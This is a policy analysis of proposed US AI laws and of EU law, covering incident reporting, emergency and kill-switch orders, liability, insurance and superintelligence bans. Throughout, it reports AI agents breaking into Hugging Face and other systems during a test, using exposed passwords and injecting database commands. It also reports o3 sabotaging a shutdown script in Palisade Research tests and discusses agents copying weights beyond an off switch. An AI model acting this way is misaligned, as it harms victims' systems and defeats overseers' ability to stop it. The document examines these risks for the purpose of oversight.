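The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would have made the break-in reportable on two grounds. The first is that a model tried to get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems. The bill exempts behavior elicited "solely" by a test designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production and the behavior doesn't indicate what it would do in production. OpenAI would have struggled to show that its test alone explained an attack on a real company.

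A developer would also have to report certain capabilities, even if nothing has gone wrong. If it learns that its model could materially speed up serious attacks on widely used software, it would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department. The same deadline would apply if the model could help with weapons or shows, without prompting, that it can greatly accelerate AI research. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models the bill covers.

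These capability reports could be more useful than incident reports, because they arrive before anyone is hurt, but they may be hard to define. A developer whose models are all good at hacking might report every new version, leaving officials to pick out the ones that matter.

In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the July breakout was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The bill would keep incident reports confidential, however. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and Congress and the president would get anonymous totals once a year, starting by January 2028.

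None of the three House bills would require a developer whose model attacked a company to notify that company. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, but a smaller company might not have. Lawmakers could close this gap with one sentence, which would help the victim more than a faster report to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public file reports, so a victim could alert the government before the developer knew about the attack. However, the Under Secretary would have to review only the developers' reports.

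### Near misses and incidents nobody looked for

The near-miss clause in Moran's bill applies only if luck prevented the harm. If an agent obtained working passwords for a power company, but the attack failed because the company happened to change them that morning, the developer would have to report the incident. If the developer's own monitor had stopped the agent, that clause would not apply, although the bill's separate clause on attempts to gain unauthorized access probably would.

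Reports of failed attempts can show a regulator which safeguards are weakening before a disaster happens. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about.

The second addition would change when the reporting period starts. Under the July bill, a company that monitors its agents poorly learns of incidents later and so reports them later. With a "should have known" rule, a regulator could argue that OpenAI ought to have noticed an attack involving about 700 of its agents by July 13. If the revision keeps the 72-hour limit, the report would then have been due on July 16, a week earlier than under the July bill. Developers would reasonably worry about officials judging them in hindsight. The law could limit that risk by tying the duty to the monitoring a company promised in its own framework.

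Fast deadlines also produce thin reports, because a company often knows little about the cause of an intrusion three days after discovering it. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports, and Moran's bill requires updates as new facts emerge, so a quick report can be completed later.

### Whether a report can be used against the company

A company may hesitate to describe its own failures to an agency that could punish it, so Moran's bill would bar anyone from using the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the report's contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. Governments could still use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and they could prove a violation with facts they found independently.

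Aviation has a version of this bargain. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes to a NASA system that removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. The system protects individuals who come forward voluntarily, but airlines must separately report accidents, and regulators can act on what they learn.

Moran's protection is harder to justify because it covers a report the company is required to make. Taken literally, it could stop an agency from ordering a developer to fix a weak sandbox the agency had learned about, unless the agency showed a risk to public safety or national security. Protecting the report from use in private lawsuits while letting regulators act on it would keep most of the benefit.

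### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The order could cover all or part of the model's training, release or internal use. For example, the Secretary could stop a developer's cyber tests but leave its public chatbot running.

An order normally begins as provisional, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow this. The developer has 10 days after being served with a provisional order to apply for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days from the application to hold the hearing and decide, and carries the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

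The provisional order would lapse by July 16, after 45 days. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order by then, with written findings and reasons. The final order would last 90 days, until October 14 if issued on July 16, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. If the developer applied for its hearing on June 1, the Secretary would have to decide by July 1, and the provisional order would end by July 8, because it lapses seven days after the hearing decision.

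The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one followed. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events." The bill does require the potential harm to be large, but its requirement that the risk be imminent is weaker than it looks. The U.S. House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition makes a risk imminent if it exists today, even if the disaster might be years away.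 A court might rely on the ordinary meaning of "imminent," but Congress should specify which meaning it intends.

The Hugging Face break-in caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so the attack alone would not have justified an order. But the Secretary could have argued that models able to break into one company could break into a hospital network or a bank, and that OpenAI was still using them internally. The bill covers internal use, so the Secretary would at least have had a possible case.

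### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) write rules requiring covered companies to remain able to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an older version. Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models," as quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*.

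The Secretary of Homeland Security could respond to an incident by ordering action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what had happened, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, save the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or remote data. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable duty to verify compliance.

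The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in effect meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date. Defying it could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the larger penalty would be more than a third of its daily revenue.

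The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm." The bill is narrower. The Secretary can act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred," so a frightening test result would not be enough.

The bill would probably also have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, the event that made the bill news. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and the break-in started inside a test. The Secretary's one decent counterargument would be that the House text defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left once they were inside Hugging Face's systems. But the text does not define "other structured testing," and OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still running.

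Even if the Secretary won that argument, the company would have to offer the system to others. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so this limit would exclude it. If one of the two models was already on sale, the limit would not have excluded that model, though the testing exemption might have. Broadband Breakfast's list of open questions about the bill included whether it would cover a case like Hugging Face's.

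Moran cosponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, and his own AI Incident Reporting Act has a better exemption. Congress could copy that exemption into the AI Kill Switch Act, so that behavior would be exempt only if the test alone had produced it. Congress could also specify that a test legally ends when a model reaches a system that its developer does not control. Extending the AI Kill Switch Act to internal models would require a separate change to its definition of a covered company.

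The bill covers models on the market very broadly. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An assistant that deletes files while tidying a folder might qualify. The Secretary could find such an incident at almost any large AI company in almost any week, and proportionality would be the main limit on the response.

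### Going to a judge, or ordering a repair

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | When the government can act | Who decides | When the company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing during the provisional order; court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | After a covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Request within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
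| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | Foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | In court, before the model has to stop |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary only | Adds orders to correct specific faults | Awaits legal text | Awaits legal text |

Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to get a court ruling before it could stop a model. The ruling could come quickly, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day or so. Gathering the evidence would take longer, and a department that had never examined the model would have little to show the judge. The clause would therefore work much better alongside mandatory reports and government testing.

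The Hugging Face break-in would have been a weak case for a stop order under Anthropic's draft. By the time OpenAI traced the attack, it was over, and OpenAI was containing the agents. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a far worse attack was coming soon.

Trahan's revision would add orders to correct a specific fault, which the other texts mostly lack. Under it, a regulator could have told OpenAI after the break-in to cut its test machines off from the internet and block communication between agents before running another hacking test. That would have fit the situation better than shutting down a model used by millions. Regulators are also more likely to use a moderate power than a drastic one.

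The July bill has a partial substitute for a power to order repairs, because an emergency order can make a model's use conditional on certain safeguards. But the Secretary must first find an imminent catastrophic risk. The revision's legal text should set a lower bar for repairs than for suspensions, because otherwise the new power would add little.

### What it takes to stop a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within minutes by disabling accounts or turning off the service. Some developers also sell their models through cloud companies, so an order to stop a model may require several firms to act.

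Stopping a model suddenly can also cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Suddenly losing a widely used model could become just as disruptive. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the department to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and to consider requiring backup systems.

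Stopping training is also technically simple. Developers save copies of a model at regular intervals, so they can stop the run and resume later from the last copy. The main cost is idle equipment. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day. Stopping a run does not destroy the model, and investigators need the saved weights and logs to work out what happened.

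Agents are harder to stop. An agent is usually a program that sends requests to a model and carries out the replies. If the program runs on a stranger's computer but the model runs on the developer's computers, cutting off access leaves the agent unable to choose its next step. But any ordinary software the agent has already installed, such as a script that copies files every night, doesn't need the model and keeps running. The victim would still have to find and remove it, and the developer would need to share its logs so that the victim knew where to look.

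An agent that has copied the model's weights to rented machines would keep running after the developer cut it off. Someone would have to trace those machines, persuade their owners to shut them down, and cancel any stolen passwords. If the agent had made further copies, nobody could be sure of finding them all.

A model could also interfere with the off switch. In May 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported on tests in which models solved math problems on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The switch in that experiment was a file the model could edit. A cutoff on separate equipment, with passwords that no agent can reach, is much safer. DHS rules should specify this separation. Otherwise, a company could pass a demonstration with a switch that its own agents could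 disable.

### Weights that are already out

An order to stop a model binds a company, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without that company. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem of copies. An order would cover altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, as well as later models trained largely on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. If a stranger had already downloaded the weights, the government could prosecute that person for hacking or making a weapon, but it could not use the order to make them delete the files.

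The AI Kill Switch Act has even less reach here because it covers companies that operate a system and offer it as a service. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside it, even if its model were as capable as any on the market. The bill does, however, require the department to consider how companies share weights when it updates its definitions each year.

For an open-weight model, then, the order has to come before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could block a release, but would need advance notice of it and evidence of what the model could do. If weights are stolen, the Secretary may have no time to issue an order first. An order could still stop the developer from training a more capable model on the same insecure systems, which would limit what could be stolen next.

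### Abuse and delay

An administration could misuse an emergency order against a company it disliked, just as it could misuse a veto over releases. To limit this risk, the FRONTIER Act would make orders expire, require the Secretary to notify Congress within three days, and bar a second provisional order based on the same facts. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other grounds, such as procurement.

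The protections have weak points. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who would have the technical staff, but the Secretary could ignore the advice. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chose, would also run the hearing on the Secretary's order. Before making a finding, the department would have to apply any methods it had published for judging these risks, which gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any. The bill requires publication of final orders only, so a company could be under an order for 45 days without the public knowing.

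Letting a court review the provisional order after about two weeks would address much of this. The government could still act within hours, and a company facing a baseless order would lose two weeks instead of six. The AI Kill Switch Act already allows immediate review, but it needs an expiry date much more than the FRONTIER Act does because its trigger is much broader.

Congress would also need to reconcile the two bills if it passed both. The FRONTIER Act would make any other federal order based largely on imminent catastrophic risk unenforceable unless the law behind it expressly referred to section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so a developer could ask a court to throw out a DHS shutdown order because it was based largely on that risk.

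Officials may also hesitate for too long. In March 2019, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash and more than four months after its first. China and the European Union had already done so. The FAA could have acted sooner but wanted evidence linking the accidents. A Secretary of Commerce facing a popular product, a powerful company and uncertain tests would be under at least as much pressure to wait.

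In the Hugging Face case, no order could have arrived in time, because nobody in government or at OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Automatic limits would have had a better chance of stopping it. A developer could program its test systems to halt every agent in a run as soon as one of them contacted an unapproved address, and could commit to this in its safety framework. Outside auditors could test the halt. A government order would then keep the run stopped until the developer had fixed the fault, since the company might be eager to restart sooner.

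## Liability and insurance

An emergency order works only if an official knows what is wrong. Liability law, which makes companies pay for harm they cause, depends much less on officials. A developer that expects to pay for break-ins by its AI agents has a reason to prevent them, and can choose a stronger sandbox, a better monitor or a later release. It knows its own system better than any regulator, and can change its precautions without waiting for an agency to amend a rule.

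At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Sen. Josh Hawley predicted that developers would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their agents if they knew they would be liable for them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

### One break-in under four legal rules

Suppose a travel company uses an agent, built on a developer's model, to collect hotel prices. The agent finds a password that a hotel chain left exposed, logs in to the chain's servers and corrupts its booking records, costing the chain $3 million. OpenAI has admitted that its agents did similar things, including using exposed passwords and injecting commands into other people's databases, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

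Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable company would. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. A monitor costing $200,000 a year that cut the yearly chance of this break-in from 10 percent to 1 percent would have saved an average of $270,000 a year, so a developer that went without it was probably negligent. The developer could argue that the travel company gave the agent too much access. A court could also reduce the award because the chain left its password exposed.

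Under strict liability, the chain only has to show that the agent caused the loss, however careful the developer was. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting, that are dangerous even when done carefully. A price-checking agent probably wouldn't qualify today.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if the victim never bought it. The chain could argue that a safer agent would have asked before using a password nobody had given it. In most states it would have to show that this design was practical. It would also have to convince the court that a model is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. But the findings in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model state bill, describe the results for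 software and AI as inconsistent.

A duty of care is the obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming someone, and a company is negligent when it breaches that duty. Courts don't always find that a company owes this duty to strangers, especially those who have lost only money. A statute can impose the duty directly and let a regulator act on a breach before anyone is hurt.

Strict liability is the only one of these rules that leaves the choice of precautions entirely to the developer. Under the others, a judge or jury may have to decide after the harm what the developer should have done. Defining adequate safeguards is still difficult at that point, but the court has a real event to examine. It may also consider published advice, such as the ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency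 issued in October. If a developer ignored those practices, a victim's lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful company does.

### Where hacking law falls short

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over break-ins that cost them at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional access. Nobody at the travel company or the developer meant to enter the hotel chain's servers. Blaming the agent is a weak defense, because the law treats software as its user's tool. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice. It is difficult, however, to prove what the people behind the tool knew.

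In two of the cases against OpenAI, plaintiffs are trying to get around this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general relies on consumer protection law and has also sued Sam Altman personally. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", which would leave a judge to choose the controls. Eight more attorneys general filed consumer suits on October 14 and Texas followed on October 23, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Those claims mostly concern what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, so even if the states win, a hacked company may collect nothing.

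### The American proposals

Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It would extend the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

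In the hotel example, the developer would probably have had reason to know, since developers test their models for hacking ability. The case would then depend on whether the developer had "reasonable safeguards", so the bill mostly works like a negligence rule with criminal penalties. The test for operators is stranger, because recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk, which is hard to apply to software. Hawley has described the aim as punishing users who deploy agents recklessly, a test that would be easier for a court to apply.

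Rep. Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm the developers' agents cause (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The hotel chain is such a third party because it has no contract with either company.

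According to Stan, the Senate negotiators' stalled draft included a duty of care that would have required companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The hotel chain's loss would have been far too small to count as catastrophic. In a larger disaster, the duty's effect would have depended largely on whether victims, or only the government, could sue over a breach.

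| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill, announced October 2026 | Extends hacking law to agents' operators and developers |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unpublished; talks stalled | Duty of care against catastrophic risks |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Treats AI systems as products |
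| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Negligence, strict liability and warranty claims |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Model state bill | Strict liability for catastrophic harm |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Duty of reasonable care, enforced by the state |
| EU Product Liability Directive | In force; national laws due December 9, 2026 | Liability for defects without proof of fault |

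Hawley's AI LEAD Act, written with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would allow claims for defective design and failure to warn. A company that only deployed the system could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would leave the cost with the developer, the company best able to change the model.

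Private contracts may shift the cost from the developer to its business customers. Dickinson Wright says one of the biggest providers now makes these customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can't stop the hotel chain from suing the developer, but it may help the developer recover the money from the travel company, which can't retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, proposes that states void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability in this way. It also proposes strict liability for catastrophes. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) classes the development of frontier models as an ultra-hazardous activity, the legal category that covers blasting.

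The White House's policy framework, by contrast, opposes holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools and asks Congress to avoid open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. There is a fair argument for not holding developers responsible when a criminal has deliberately defeated good safeguards, but it doesn't apply to the hotel break-in, which involved no misuse.

### SB 1047 and the veto

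California came close to enacting a duty of care in 2024. State Sen. Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors.

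The original bill would have let the attorney general sue over careless practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic objected that officials would end up second-guessing safety methods that were still experimental, and proposed holding companies responsible for results instead. In August 2024, Wiener limited the penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. A first violation could cost up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model, or up to $30 million for a model with $300 million in computing costs. Victims could still sue under ordinary law.

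OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the idea of a written safety plan but created no new liability for harm.

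### The European Union

The EU has dropped its main proposal on AI liability, the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove that a developer's fault caused their loss. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation.

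Europeans will instead rely on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after that date. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was at fault. If the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, or the company withholds evidence, a court can presume the defect.

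Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hotel chain would get nothing. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses or property used only for work. England and Wales may follow part of this model, since the Law Commission proposed in October to treat AI systems as products.

### A company can lose only what it has

Liability works well for the hotel chain's $3 million but much worse for a catastrophe. If a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $1 billion. The company can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only $10 million, a hundredth of the expected harm.

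Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce the company's expected liability by only $5 million, so a company that cared only about its legal bills would not buy it. Strict liability wouldn't help, because the company's payout is limited by its wealth, not by what the victims can prove.

The gap is smaller for the richest developers. A company worth $500 billion would have an expected loss of $500 million, and the same safeguard would reduce that by $250 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. But victims would collect much less than $500 billion, because most of the company's value is expected future profit, which the disaster would wipe out. Its managers might also discount a risk that had never materialized, and racing competitors gives them a reason to do so.

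### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry insurance. This would make more money available for damages and give insurers a stake in prevention. An insurer that had agreed to cover $20 billion would want to inspect the company's sandbox, and could charge less if the sandbox was secure. If the premium didn't depend on the company's precautions, the company would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

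Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must carry private insurance, now $500 million for each large plant site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator pays into a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that amount and leaves any further compensation to Congress. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, although five companies could not spread the cost as widely as the owners of more than 90 reactors can.

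Insurance wouldn't close most of the gap. With $20 billion of cover on top of its own $10 billion, the company in the example would have $30 billion, enough to pay 3 percent of a $1 trillion loss. According to the broker Aon, the world's reinsurers held a little over $700 billion in capital in 2025, so no market could cover the whole loss. Insurers would also have to guess at prices, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate from.

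Some insurers are excluding AI risk in 2026, while others are covering it. Since January, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from Verisk, an industry data company, that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W.R. Berkley has drafted broader exclusions for other policies. A travel company whose policy has one of these exclusions might have to pay for its agent's break-in itself. Munich Re and newer specialists such as Armilla sell cover for AI errors, usually for much smaller sums than a frontier developer would need.

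AI developers have little insurance against large claims. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03 percent of a trillion-dollar claim. According to the same report, insurers were reluctant to offer more because one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once.

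### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen, so the developer would pay while it still had money.

In the example, the company already expects to pay $10 million of the $1 billion, which leaves $990 million. The extra award needed to cover the remainder depends on how often near misses occur.

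| Chance of a near miss over the same period | Extra damages needed for each one |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | $1.98 billion |
| 10 percent | $9.9 billion |
| 1 percent | $99 billion |

If near misses are common, the company could survive the award and would have a strong reason to avoid the next one. If they are rare, the award would bankrupt it and the original problem would return. The court would also need a reliable estimate of the chance of disaster, a difficulty verifiers would also face under the FRONTIER Act's risk-benefit test. Even an award that was far too low would be better than charging nothing for the risk.

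American law would have to change first. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss would rarely be constitutional, which would limit the hotel chain to about $27 million. Many near misses also have no victim with a reason to sue. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes Anthropic agents that sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia and avoided a fee on a Georgia state website. Fines set by statute would work better for such cases, but they would conflict with the protection for developers' own reports in Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act.

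### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits if it meets set conditions, such as passing an audit. The first draft of California's SB 813 offered one to certified developers. Supporters argue that developers will open their systems to outsiders more willingly if they get legal protection in return, and that expert reviewers judge safeguards better than juries do. A company that knows what the law requires can also plan its spending.

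Critics reply that a safe harbor matters only when something has gone wrong, which often means the auditor missed a danger. The victims would then bear the loss. The developer would also have less reason to do more than the audit required, even though it knows more about the model than the auditor does.

Lawmakers can also protect developers from liability without requiring an audit. The federal RISE Act, a 2025 bill unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would do so for claims over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use the developers' AI. The protection would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation, according to the text on congress.wiki.

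In the United States, federal approval can protect medical device makers from lawsuits that drug makers still face. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that the strictest form of federal approval for a medical device blocks most state suits over its design. A year later, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a suit over an inadequate warning. Drugs have stayed on the market without the device makers' protection, so an industry can operate under both government review and lawsuits.

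The trillion-dollar example suggests that safe harbors make the least sense for ordinary harms. A $10 billion company can pay a $3 million claim in full, so liability gives it the right incentive, which a safe harbor removes. For a trillion-dollar disaster, the same company's expected liability is only $10 million, so lawmakers would give up little deterrence by granting a safe harbor in exchange for a demanding audit. The safe harbor in SB 813's first draft covered ordinary injuries.

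A compromise that protected developers only from punitive damages would remove Weil's remedy for near misses. A better one would treat a passed audit as evidence of reasonable care that the victim could rebut. The hotel chain could still win by showing that the developer had hidden earlier break-ins from its auditor or had ignored a known weakness.

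## Bans and limits on the pace of development

Rules on liability, audits and testing let developers build more capable models as long as they take enough care. Some lawmakers want to forbid certain models no matter how careful the developer is, or to pause the most advanced work.

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. No major lab paused. By September 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London were backing bills to ban superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

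### What the Sanders-Casar bill would ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on September 23. Several employees of leading AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

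The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Other advanced development would pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a way to review models.

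The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The EU uses the same threshold, while the American state laws use one ten times higher. The pause would limit developers to roughly the training scale of 2023, but their systems could be more capable than that year's because training methods have improved.

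After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop a qualifying model and its approval to deploy one. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forced to dissolve and lose their charters, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An executive who trained a model knowing that it might develop a banned trait could be guilty if it did.

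### Testing the definition

Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence within three weeks. On September 3, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they described it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

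The later wording is narrower, but it still leaves unclear which humans a model should be compared with. Suppose regulators test a model in ten fields, and it beats the average adult in nine and the leading specialists in two. A ban on building models that exceed humans in most fields would cover this one if "humans" means average adults, but not if it means leading specialists.

Evidence from 2026 supports either side of the debate over whether to limit the pace of development. In September, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The same month, Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

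The definition also covers a system able to destroy or disempower humanity. No current model is known to be close to having this ability, and nobody could safely test for it directly. A regulator would have to infer the danger from lesser abilities, which is presumably why the bill lists six precursors. The sponsors' statements and summaries of the bill mention four of them.

| Trait | What developers and testers have reported | Would a 2026 frontier model meet it? |
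|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code in May and "leads" 26 percent of its AI research work, under human supervision | Probably |
| Can get into secured systems without authorization | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each broke into outside systems | Yes |
| Can keep operating when a person tries to shut it down | OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script in Palisade Research's tests | Arguably, if someone gives it access to the switch |
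| Can develop biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons | Depends on whether helping an expert counts as developing |

Crowell & Moring treat the first three traits as part of the definition of superintelligence, while Reason, quoting the bill, calls them precursors. The distinction affects the remedy because, according to the sponsors, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but if a system is a superintelligence, it would supervise the system's destruction.

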